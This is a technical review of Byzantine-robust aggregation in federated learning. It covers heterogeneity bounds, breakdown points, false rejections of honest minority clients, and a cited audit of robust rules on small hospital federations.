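A fixed limit $G$ is too strict for some ordinary problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest clients that fit a single parameter $w$. One client's gradient is $w$, and the other's is always zero because its data do not depend on the parameter. The spread is $w^2/4$, which exceeds the limit set by any fixed $G$ when $w$ is large enough.

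They therefore use a looser condition called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity, in which honest clients may disagree more when the model is far from its best point:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\rVert^2 .$$

$G$ bounds the disagreement at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ limits how fast the disagreement can grow away from that model. In the two-client example, the average gradient is $w/2$ and its square is $w^2/4$, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ satisfy the condition.

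Allouah and colleagues prove that a training method can guarantee an average honest loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

$\mu$ measures how sharply the honest clients' average loss curves upwards around its minimum. The breakdown point, $1/(2+B^2)$, is the share of malicious clients at which no guarantee is possible. The table applies both formulas to a federation of 20 clients.

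| $B$ | Breakdown point | Most malicious clients tolerable | $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$ with three malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 | 1.50 |

With three malicious clients and the same $G$, the error floor is seven times as high at $B = 2$ as at $B = 0$.

The breakdown point falls below one half because some honest clients have no evidence on a given question. Suppose ten clinics train a model, three of them are malicious, and one parameter matters only for patients with a rare disease. Four clinics have no such patients, so their gradient for this parameter is always zero. Three clinics send gradients that pull it towards 100, and three send gradients that pull it towards 0. The malicious clinics could be either group, so the best value for the honest clinics could be 100 or 0. The server cannot settle this by majority, because the four clinics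 without such patients provide no evidence for either value. The attackers make up 30% of all clients but half of those with relevant data, and they could pull the parameter towards a million as easily as towards 100.

The share of attackers in this example is exactly at the breakdown point. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to the preferred value. At a distance $d$ from that value, three honest clinics have a gradient of size $d$ and four have a gradient of zero. The spread of these gradients is $12d^2/49$ and their squared average is $9d^2/49$, so $B^2 = 4/3$ and $G = 0$. The breakdown point is therefore $1/(2 + 4/3)$, or 30%.

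Allouah's team also found a breakdown point below one half in an experiment. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients that each held images of a single digit, and added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed their updates. They tested four robust rules, each combined with a step that averages every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once more than a quarter of all clients were malicious, which is the breakdown point the formula gives for $B^2 = 2$.

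Measuring $B$ for a real federation is harder. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is always large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of any honest client's loss. A ratio $L_{\max}/\mu$ of 10 gives $B^2 = 19$ and a breakdown point of about 5%. This formula can be far too pessimistic. For the ten clients that send 0 or 1, it gives $B^2 = 1$, although $B = 0$ is enough. For MNIST, the team had to estimate $G$ and $B$ with a rule of thumb.

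### Would more data per clinic help?

Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculated the disagreement among honest clients directly for regression instead of assuming a limit on it. They found two causes. The first is chance, because each client sees only a limited sample with noisy labels. This part shrinks as clients use more fresh samples per round, and so does their equivalent of $B^2$. With enough samples, their guarantee holds for any share of malicious clients below one half. The second is real difference between the honest clients, measured by the average squared distance between the models that would suit each one. The error bound for a robust rule multiplies this difference by a fixed factor that more data does not remove.

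Their result also depends on the assumption that every client's inputs vary equally in all directions, which gives every clinic evidence on every parameter. This excludes the rare disease, because more records would not help a clinic that never treats it.

In the worst case, extra records may not help. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) derives a lower bound on error for federations that must also hide each client's entire dataset. The bound does not depend on the number of records per client, because a client might hold many identical copies of one record. A specialist clinic's data is less extreme, but even with a thousand similar cases, its update still differs from those of other clients.

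### The cost of guarding against absent attackers

A robust rule also has an error floor when every client is honest. Researchers rate such rules by a robustness coefficient $\kappa$ (unrelated to the setting of the same name in FoolsGold). A rule that allows for $f$ malicious clients out of $n$ has coefficient $\kappa$ if, whichever $n-f$ clients are honest, the squared distance between the rule's result and the average of those clients' updates is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of those updates.

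In the ten-number example, a rule that allows for three malicious clients meets the definition only if it returns exactly 0, because the seven clients that sent 0 might be the honest ones and their spread is zero. If all ten are honest, that result misses the true average by 0.3. The squared error is 0.09 and the spread is 0.21, so $\kappa$ is at least 0.09/0.21, or 3/7. Soft weighting that leaves the other three clients any influence does not meet the definition for any $\kappa$.

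Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, studied this case, in which a federation uses a robust rule but has no attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the analysis to any number of attackers. If the rule allows for $\hat f$ malicious clients and only $f$ exist, the unavoidable error is proportional to

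$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}\,G^2 .$$

The error grows with $\hat f$ even when $f$ is zero, and $G^2$ multiplies it, so unusual honest clients make excess caution more expensive.

Chen's team tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean set to allow for $\hat f$ malicious clients. They used Dirichlet parameters of α = 10 (similar data across clients) and α = 0.1 (very different data across clients). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

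| $\hat f$ | $\hat f/(16-\hat f)$ | No attackers, α = 10 | No attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 79.6 | 53.0 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 43.7 |

With no attackers present, a rule that allowed for seven lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points when clients had similar data and by 22 points when their data differed. Allowing for too few attackers was worse. When four clients sent random noise and the rule allowed for two, the model did no better than guessing. An operator who doesn't know the number of attackers therefore has good reason to overestimate it, but doing so makes the model less accurate in a heterogeneous federation.

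Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, give a sharper floor on the squared gradient for rules whose $\kappa$ is above the smallest possible value. They prove that the squared gradient is at most $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, up to a constant, and that this error is unavoidable in the worst case. With 20 clients, three of them malicious, and $B = 1$, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$, or about 0.21, which gives a floor of about $0.27\,G^2$. A rule with $\kappa = 0.5$ has a floor of about $G^2$, nearly four times as high.

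### Why a longer record does not settle the matter

A reputation score averages out noise between rounds, but if a children's hospital differs from other clients in every round, that difference remains. A longer record therefore makes the server more certain that the hospital is different without showing why.

An attacker can imitate an honest client with unusual data throughout training, as the malicious clients do in the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues. The entire record of the federation is then the same whether those clients are honest or malicious, so remembering past rounds doesn't help the server tell which they are.

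Ruan and colleagues' bounds separate the noise from clients training on small random batches, $\sigma^2$, from lasting differences between clients, $G^2$. Without momentum, the error floor is proportional to $\kappa(\sigma^2 + G^2)/(1-\kappa B^2)$. If each client instead sends a running average of its own gradients, $\sigma^2$ disappears from the floor but $G^2$ remains.

Their experiments on MNIST with 17 honest clients showed the same split. When clients had similar data but trained on one image at a time, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, and adding momentum closed the gap. When clients had very different data and trained on batches of 64 images, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did worse than plain averaging.

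### What the theorems leave open

The error floor disappears if $G = 0$, which happens when a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero, and an attacker that keeps pushing the model away stands out late in training. Karimireddy's team consider this realistic because modern networks often have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. Their guarantee also requires $B^2 < 1/(60\,c f/n)$, where $c$ depends on the robust rule. With $c = 1$ and a tenth of clients malicious, $B^2$ must be below 0.17. The rare-disease example also has $G = 0$ but fails because $B$ is too large.

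Even where the condition holds, clients come to agree only late in training, while a reputation system starts scoring them in the first rounds, when they disagree most. No model can fit the data of two hospitals that label the same scan differently.

The worst-case lower bounds show that every rule fails for some combination of honest data and malicious behaviour, but they don't estimate how often an honest clinic gets a low score in an ordinary federation. An attacker that sends random noise is easy to spot, and few real attackers know enough to imitate a children's hospital.

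The bounds also assume that the server has only the clients' messages. Ruan and colleagues explicitly exclude trust scores based on a clean dataset at the server. Such a score can do better than the bounds allow if the dataset covers the unusual patients. If it doesn't, the dataset gives the server no more evidence about them.

The theorems also measure the average loss over all honest clients, which can hide a large loss at a minority client. Suppose only one of 50 honest clinics treats a certain disease, and one parameter matters only for that disease. The parameter starts at 0, its best value is 1, and the clinic's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and 1. If the server excludes the clinic in every round, the parameter stays at 0 and the clinic's loss stays at 0.5 when it could have been zero. The average loss over the 50 clinics is only 0.01 higher than it could have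 been, so the server can ignore the clinic and still meet a guarantee that allows an average error of 0.01.

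## How many honest clients are mislabelled, and what does that cost?

Researchers estimate how often an honest client gets a low score in ordinary training by running simulations in which they know which clients are malicious and counting the server's mistakes.

### Measuring the mistakes

The false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that the server flags as malicious. Recall is the share of attackers that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged clients that are attackers. When Fung's team scored updates on balanced MNIST images, all five attackers and nine of the ten honest clients got negative scores. A server that flagged every client with a negative score would have had a recall of 100%, a false-positive rate of 90% and a precision of 5/14, or 36%.

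A single false-positive rate can obscure how unevenly errors are spread among honest clients. Suppose a federation has 95 honest clients, ten of them minority clients, and the server flags 9.5 of the 95 in an average round, a rate of 10%. If eight of those flags fall on minority clients, the rate is 80% for them and under 2% for the other 85.

Soft weighting flags nobody, so it needs a different measure. One option is to divide the aggregation weight $p_k$ that the server gives an honest client by the weight that client would have under FedAvg:

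$$r_k = \frac{p_k}{n_k/n}.$$

A value of 1 means the client has its usual influence, and 0 means the server has excluded it. For the three honest clinics in the earlier example, the majority rule gives 1.18 to each clinic in the chain and 0.63 to the independent one. FoolsGold gives 0 to each clinic in the chain and 3 to the independent one.

If a server correctly excludes four attackers from a federation of 20 equal clients, this ratio should rise to 1.25 for every honest client, so an honest client whose ratio is still 1 has lost weight relative to the other honest clients. The ratio also depends on design choices unrelated to trust. FLTrust ignores dataset size, so if two hospitals with 100 and 10,000 scans get equal trust scores, their ratios are about 50 and 0.5.

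### Rare attackers make most flags wrong

A detector's precision depends on how many clients are malicious. If five of 100 clients are malicious, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 4.5 attackers and 9.5 honest clients on average, so about two in three flags are wrong. If 20 are malicious, the same detector flags an average of 18 attackers and eight honest clients, and fewer than one in three flags is wrong.

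| Malicious clients out of 100 | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 92% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 31% | 0.78 |
| 40 | 36 | 6 | 14% | 0.88 |

The F1 score rises from 0.15 to 0.88 although the detector never changes. A paper that reports only F1, as FLARE does, therefore gives little information about how a defence would treat honest clients in a federation with fewer attackers.

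Plain detection accuracy is no better as a measure. With five malicious clients, the detector in the table classifies 90% of clients correctly, less than the 95% a server would get by flagging no one.

A designer can improve precision by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a client. With five malicious clients and the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% for only one flag in ten to be wrong. A rule that excludes a fixed number of clients can't achieve this. If it always drops 20 of 100 clients and only five are malicious, it drops at least 15 honest ones, however good its scores are.

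A defence with low precision can still be worth keeping. Losing nine honest clients to stop four or five attackers may be worthwhile if the remaining clients can represent the honest ones lost.

### How common are attackers?

Most experiments assume many attackers. Cao's team made 20% of clients malicious when they tested FLTrust, and *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) also reports results with 20% corrupted. At those levels, most flagged clients would be malicious, but researchers chose the levels as test conditions rather than measuring them.

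Around 2021, attack papers assumed that an adversary could control up to 25% of clients, and defence papers assumed up to 50%. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that these fractions are unrealistic for large federations. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Two of the paper's four researchers worked at Google, which develops Gboard.

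They tested much smaller fractions on three datasets: FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records. They distinguished data poisoning, in which a malicious client trains normally on corrupted data, from model poisoning, in which it alters its update directly. All the attacks were untargeted, so the results don't cover backdoors. The table shows accuracy in per cent under plain averaging.

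| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems fair for data poisoning, but one malicious client in 10,000 lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten percentage points when it could alter its update directly. Existing robust aggregation rules lost less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Capping the length of updates protected the model about as well as the more elaborate rules, and it doesn't require the server to decide which clients are malicious.

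If 0.1% of clients are malicious and a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, about 99% of the clients it flags are honest. At the same 0.1% rate, a round of 50 randomly chosen phones has about a 5% chance of including any malicious ones, so a rule that excludes a few clients every round would exclude only honest ones in about 19 rounds out of 20.

Shejwalkar's team based their ranges on the cost and difficulty of taking over many devices. They did not count attackers in a running system, and researchers still lack a good count. The ranges also leave out honest clients with faulty equipment or wrong labels, which Avent and colleagues thought might outnumber attackers. If a server is also meant to exclude these clients, the base rate may be higher, but nobody seems to know by how much.

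### Counting rejected minority updates

Few studies count false positives among minority clients separately. Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) did so in *Fair Detection of Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, using three public datasets:

- Adult Income, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and the minority is Black people.
- Athletes, where it predicts whether an Olympic competitor is at least 175 cm tall and the minority is men from South and Southeast Asian countries.
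- Bank Marketing, where it predicts whether a Portuguese bank's customer will take out a term deposit and the minority is divorced people.

The Adult Income and Bank Marketing simulations each had 30 majority clients, 19 minority clients and one malicious client. The Athletes simulation had 60, 29 and one. Each client held 1,500 records, 1,400 of them for training. The malicious client flipped the labels of some minority records. On Adult Income, for example, 45% of its records described low-income Black people labelled as high earners, and the rest described Black people who did earn more than $50,000. Its data therefore looked much like a minority client's.

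The baseline defence was a distance rule. The server averages all updates and measures each update's distance $d_k$ from the average. It accepts the update only if

$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\ \le\ d_k\ \le\ Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the distances. Singh's team compared this rule with three alternatives, all of which try to recognise a cluster of similar outliers as a minority group.

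The first alternative groups clients by attributes they declare, such as sex, age and ethnicity. An algorithm called microaggregation puts clients with similar attributes into clusters of at least $k$ members, and the server applies the distance rule inside each cluster. An honest minority client is then compared only with clients that have similar attributes.

The second fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to all the updates and rejects any that are very improbable under it. A minority group can have its own bell-shaped distribution in the mixture. The third uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense regions, and rejects updates with too few close neighbours. Neither method requires clients to declare anything.

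The table shows how many updates from honest minority clients each method rejected over 100 rounds. The percentages are false-positive rates for minority clients, assuming every client took part in every round, as in the algorithm the researchers describe.

| Dataset | Distance rule | Declared attributes | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 183 (9.6%) | 102 (5.4%) | 131 (6.9%) | 126 (6.6%) |
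| Athletes | 385 (13.3%) | 213 (7.3%) | 227 (7.8%) | 234 (8.1%) |
| Bank Marketing | 271 (14.3%) | 158 (8.3%) | 172 (9.1%) | 164 (8.6%) |

Grouping by declared attributes cut wrong rejections by 42% to 45%, and the other two methods cut them by 28% to 41%. The improvement was consistent across the datasets, but wrong rejections remained common. With one attacker and 100 rounds, the server could make at most 100 correct rejections. On Adult Income, at least 65% of the distance rule's rejections were therefore wrong, and at least half were wrong even with grouping by declared attributes. On Athletes, the minimums were 79% and 68%. The true shares could be higher, because these figures leave out majority clients that the server wrongly rejected.

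Majority clients probably lost many updates too. Singh and colleagues report that, under the distance rule, the two groups' rejection rates for honest updates mostly differed by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points. (One value, 0.238 on Adult Income, looks like a misprint for 0.0238.) If minority clients had the higher rate, the rule rejected about 7% of majority updates on Adult Income and 10% to 13% on the other two datasets. Most of the errors would then come from the rule rejecting too many updates from both groups, and being in the minority would add only a little.

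That small gap may not carry over to a federation with only a few unusual clients. Minority clients made up 39% of honest clients in two of the simulations and 33% in the third. A group that large shifts the average update towards its own, which reduces its distance from the average. A single children's hospital would shift the average far less. It would also gain little from the alternatives, since it would have no similar clients to form a cluster with.

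The totals also don't show how the rejections were spread across clients. On Adult Income, the 183 rejections could mean that each of the 19 minority clients lost about ten rounds out of 100, which would do little harm, or that two clients lost more than 90 rounds each, which would nearly remove their data from training.

### Did the alternatives still stop the attacker?

A method that accepts every update has no false positives, so false-positive counts are informative only alongside recall. Singh's team don't report how often any method rejected the attacker. Their evidence on the attack is that the model was less accurate on the attacker's records than on honest clients' records, but they don't specify whether the attacker's records kept their false labels.

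The question matters most for clusters of three, the size that gave the best accuracy with declared attributes. By the usual definitions of a quartile, the distance rule can never reject anyone in a group of three. If the distances are 1, 1 and 100, the quartiles are 1 and 50.5, so the upper limit is 124.75 and the outlier passes. With $k = 3$, the microaggregation algorithm gives nearly every cluster exactly three members, so the rule would almost never reject honest minority clients or attackers. The published counts are not close to zero, so they may come from larger clusters, but the paper doesn't give the value of $k$ behind them.

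### What the rejections did to accuracy

The next table shows accuracy in per cent when clients took two local steps per round, the number that Singh and colleagues found worked best. The first column of figures is for a model trained centrally on pooled data without an attacker.

| Dataset and group | Central training | Distance rule | Declared attributes, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, Black | 87.3 | 91.3 | 95.9 |
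| Adult Income, other | 90.2 | 93.6 | 98.7 |
| Athletes, South Asian | 89.4 | 94.0 | 96.9 |
| Athletes, other | 92.8 | 95.9 | 99.8 |
| Bank Marketing, divorced | 85.7 | 91.6 | 97.4 |
| Bank Marketing, other | 88.0 | 93.9 | 98.9 |

When the server judged clients within their own groups, accuracy rose by three to six points for minority groups and by four to five points for majority groups, so the gap between them narrowed on Bank Marketing but widened on the other two datasets.

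DBSCAN's settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. On Athletes, DBSCAN reached 95% to 96% for the minority with its best settings and 89% to 93% with its worst, while the distance rule reached 92% to 94%. To choose the settings, an operator would need to know how many similar clients to expect.

The central-training column raises a doubt about the whole table. A federation with an attacker should not beat a model trained on the pooled data, yet even the distance rule did so by three to six points. The way the researchers assigned records to clients may explain this, because the clients need more records than the datasets contain. On Adult Income, 19 minority clients with 1,500 records each need 28,500 records, but the dataset has only 4,228 Black people. The minority clients need 43,500 records on Athletes, which has 7,851 minority records, and 28,500 on Bank Marketing, which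 has 5,207. Even the majority clients need 45,000 records on both Adult Income and Bank Marketing, which have about 41,000 and 40,000 majority records.

The paper doesn't explain where the extra records came from. The researchers may have copied records or let clients overlap. In that case, the same people would appear in several clients' datasets, and one client's test records could be in another's training data, which would inflate accuracy. Minority clients would also send more similar updates than real minority clients do, which would help every method that looks for clusters. The counts of rejected updates are therefore better evidence that the distance rule makes many errors than that the alternatives would halve those errors in practice.

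The simulated clients were also unusual because each held records from only one group. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that each client belongs to a single group in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*. A real hospital treats patients from many groups, so its update would usually be less extreme, but it also could not declare one set of attributes for all its patients.

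### Rare classes lose the most

When a server drops the clients that hold a rare class, the model stops learning that class. Bao and He (2022), who developed BOBA, call this selection bias. They found that when each client holds only a few classes, leading robust rules lose much accuracy on particular classes. This fits the test by Karimireddy's team, in which models trained with robust rules learned only the most common digits.

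Average accuracy, like average loss, hides this. If the model stops recognising a skin condition that makes up 2% of the test images, overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points.

When clients' data differ enough, false positives can do more harm than an attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) finds that plain averaging can beat robust rules under these conditions if the attackers only corrupt their labels. This makes sense because such attackers still train normally, so their updates are about the normal size. The robust rule then discards a good deal of honest information to prevent limited damage. The result doesn't apply to attackers that can send arbitrary updates.

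Removing the defence can also harm minority groups. According to *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair*, a robust training method may itself make the model unfair, but without one an attacker can make it unfair on purpose.

### The price when nobody attacks

When every client is honest, a rule that allows for $\hat f$ malicious clients out of $n$ has a robustness coefficient $\kappa$ of at least $\hat f/(n - \hat f)$. Yang and colleagues show that the trimmed mean achieves this minimum, so no rule that allows for the same number of malicious clients has a better worst case. With 20 clients, $\kappa$ is 0.05 when the rule allows for one malicious client, 0.25 for four and 0.82 for nine. The combined update can miss the true average by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times the clients' typical distance from it, which is 23%, 50% or 90% of that distance in these three cases.

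The coordinate-wise median has no setting for the number of attackers. Its coefficient equals that of a trimmed mean set for the maximum number of attackers, which is 0.82 for 20 clients. A federation that uses the median therefore always accepts the error of maximum trimming, even if it expects no attackers.

Chen and colleagues prove the matching result for whole training runs, using a federation much like the one with ten numbers. If training converges, the error comes entirely from losing the influence of the $\hat f$ honest clients that the rule has to ignore.

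The measured loss of accuracy varies a lot between rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and heterogeneous data. In that setting, plain averaging was as accurate as it was without an attack.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Loss against averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6 | 0 |
| Cap on update length | 86.6 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 0 |
| MultiKrum | 86.2 | 0.4 |
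| Median | 84.2 | 2.4 |
| Krum | 46.9 | 39.7 |

Krum loses the most because it keeps only one client's update per round. The trimmed mean's perfect score may be misleading, since Shejwalkar's team set it to trim as many values as there are malicious clients, so it may have trimmed nothing here.

The trimmed mean lost more accuracy in the test by Chen's team, where there were only 16 clients and each was harder to replace. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, setting it to tolerate one attacker lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Setting it to tolerate seven lowered accuracy by 22 points, but by only 3.8 points at a parameter of 1.

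### Guessing the number of attackers

If a rule allows for too many attackers, the error rises but stays bounded. Chen and colleagues prove that if it allows for too few, training can diverge, meaning the error grows without limit.

Their experiment shows how lopsided these mistakes are. Four of the 16 clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three guesses by the operator.

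| Dirichlet parameter | Allows for 3 | Allows for 4 (correct) | Allows for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (similar data) | 25.7 | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| 0.1 (very different data) | 11.5 | 54.6 | 43.7 |

Guessing one too few lost 43 to 50 points, while guessing three too many lost under two points when clients had similar data and 11 when their data differed greatly.

An operator who isn't sure that there are any attackers also has to consider how much accuracy the defence loses if there are none. Let $c$ be that loss, and let $g$ be the accuracy that the defence saves when there is an attack. The defence raises expected accuracy only if the probability of an attack is above $c/(c+g)$. The table applies this to Chen's figures, comparing a trimmed mean that allows for four attackers with plain averaging.

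| Dirichlet parameter | Cost if nobody attacks, $c$ | Saving if four attack, $g$ | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 65.8 | 3% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 64.1 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 17.1 | 44.6 | 28% |

When clients have similar data, the defence is worth using even if an attack is unlikely, but when their data are very different, it is worth using only if the operator expects an attack in more than about one training run in four. Allowing for two attackers is not a useful compromise, because it loses 12.6 points when there are none and gives no protection against four.

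The break-even probabilities are based on a crude attack, in which noisy updates ruin the model. An operator could easily notice the collapse and start again, which lowers the value of defending in advance. A cap on update length might also stop much of the noise while doing less harm. A subtle attack would do less damage than noise, making $g$ smaller, but it could stay in the model unnoticed for much longer.

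## What happens when only a few hospitals train together?

Most of the experiments above simulated ten or more clients, often of equal size. Hospital federations are smaller, and their data is less evenly divided. FLamby, a benchmark of seven healthcare datasets split by where the records came from, has between two and six institutions in each federation. A server that compares clients with one another can make few comparisons in a group this small, and a single hospital may hold more than half the data.

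### Too few clients for the rules

Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers, which Blanchard and colleagues proved, needs at least $2f+3$ clients. With four hospitals, one of them an attacker, the server would score each update by its distance to just one neighbour. If the attacker copies an honest hospital's update, that distance is zero, the lowest possible score, and the server uses the copied update for the round. The attacker can therefore choose which honest hospital's update the server uses.

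The table gives the smallest federation in which each rule works. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Bulyan uses Krum to pick candidates and then trims their extreme values.

| Rule | Clients needed for one attacker | For two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median, centred clipping | 3 | 5 |
| Krum, MultiKrum | 5 | 7 |
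| Bulyan | 7 | 11 |

With four hospitals and one attacker, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, because it drops the highest and lowest of the four values and averages the middle two. Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method, which first averages small groups of updates, needs more than $2f$ groups of at least two clients to handle $f$ attackers, so four hospitals can't use it against even one.

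*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) describes a version of Krum that relaxes this limit by counting one more neighbour, and it has a guarantee whenever honest clients are the majority. But the guarantee is weak, because with four clients and one attacker it allows a squared error of up to nine times the spread of the honest updates.

No aggregation rule can do very well when only a few hospitals train together. Bareilles and colleagues give a lower bound of $f/(n-2f)$ on the robustness coefficient κ, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. κ is therefore at least 0.5 for one attacker among four clients, 0.25 for one among six, and 1 for two among six. In the worst case, the combined update then misses the honest average by at least 71%, 50% or 100% of the honest clients' typical distance from it. The bound depends only on the share of malicious clients, but even one attacker is a large share of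 a small federation, and one in four gives the same bound as 25 in 100.

### How the audit worked

Malkani's November 2026 audit tested eight rules on three FLamby datasets: plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping.

| Dataset | Task | Share of training data, largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predict a yes-or-no diagnosis | Cleveland 40.9%, Hungary 35.4%, VA 17.5%, Switzerland 6.2% |
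| Breast cancer | Rank patients by risk of death | Northeast 28.6%, West 18.9%, South 18.0%, Midwest 14.9%, Europe 14.9%, Canada 4.6% |
| Skin lesions | Classify lesions in photographs | Six centres: 53.4%, 17.0%, 14.5%, 9.7%, 3.5%, 1.9% |

The heart results use plain accuracy. The breast cancer results use the C-index, the chance that the model correctly ranks two patients by risk. The skin results use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each lesion type so that rare types count as much as common ones.

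Malkani ran the rules both with equal votes and with votes weighted by each hospital's number of records. Every hospital took a turn as the attacker, and so did every pair. The attacks included flipped labels, reversed updates, random noise and updates designed to resemble honest ones. Of 84,344 planned results, 30,130 were impossible because the rule needed more clients than the federation had. The other 54,214 were actual training runs.

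The audit also includes a matched control for each attack, in which Malkani repeated the run without the attacking hospital and trained the other hospitals on the same batches of data. The drop from the clean run to the control comes from losing that hospital's honest data, and the further drop from the control to the attacked run is the damage from the attack.

The audit seems careful. Malkani fixed most settings in advance, recorded the dates of later changes, and first reproduced the 74.8% overall accuracy that FLamby published for the heart data. The audit's main limitation is that all the models are linear, including the skin model, which trains one layer on top of a frozen image network.

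### A hospital with more than half the data

To compute a weighted median, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter and adds up their weights in that order until the sum passes half the total. On the skin data, the other five centres together hold only 46.6% of the weight, so the weighted median is always centre 0's value. If centre 0 sends 5 and the others all send 1, the weighted median is 5.

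Centre 0 therefore determined the model entirely under the weighted median, and almost entirely under the weighted geometric median, even when every hospital was honest. Accuracy at centre 1 was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% with weighted averaging. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the federation.

When centre 0 attacked, the weighted median's balanced accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing. When two of the other centres attacked, the model did not get worse, because their updates already had no effect on it.

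No hospital in the heart data has a majority when all of them take part, but one can if another is absent. Without Hungary, Cleveland's share rises from 40.9% to 63.4%. A trust scheme that excludes one hospital could therefore let another dominate training.

Ignoring dataset size can also worsen results. With honest hospitals, weighting plain averages by size raised the average result by 5.2 points on the skin data, 3.4 on the heart data and 0.6 on the breast cancer data. Malkani advises giving hospitals equal votes when filtering updates and weighting by data share only afterwards. The trimmed mean and MultiKrum work this way. An attack by centre 0 lowered their results by 3.0 and 1.7 points respectively, compared with 25.1 for the weighted median.

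Members could also agree to contribute similar amounts of data. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such federations and list this among the proposed solutions. In the skin data, the smallest centre has 351 images. If every centre used only that many, the federation would train on 11% of its images.

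### Attack damage or missing data?

Every rule appears to perform badly when the largest hospital attacks, because the federation loses its best source of data whether or not the defence works. The table breaks down the performance loss, in percentage points, for attacks by centre 0 on the skin data. The attack figures are averages over several attacks, excluding A Little Is Enough, which Malkani could not compare fairly with the controls.

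| Rule | Lost honest data | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal votes | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median, equal votes | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Trimmed mean, equal votes | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Geometric median, equal votes | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Centred clipping, equal votes | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Median, weighted by data | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Geometric median, weighted by data | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| Centred clipping, weighted by data | 15.6 | 16.1 |

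The robust rules with equal votes lost 7.5 to 10.4 points from missing data and only 2.3 to 3.8 from the attack. An operator who saw only the total drop might abandon a defence that was working.

The pattern is even stronger on the heart data, but the label "lost honest data" is misleading there. When Cleveland left, the median lost 19.1 points, while the plain average lost 8.2 with equal votes and 1.9 with weighted votes. The same records were missing each time, so much of the median's loss must come from taking a median over only three hospitals.

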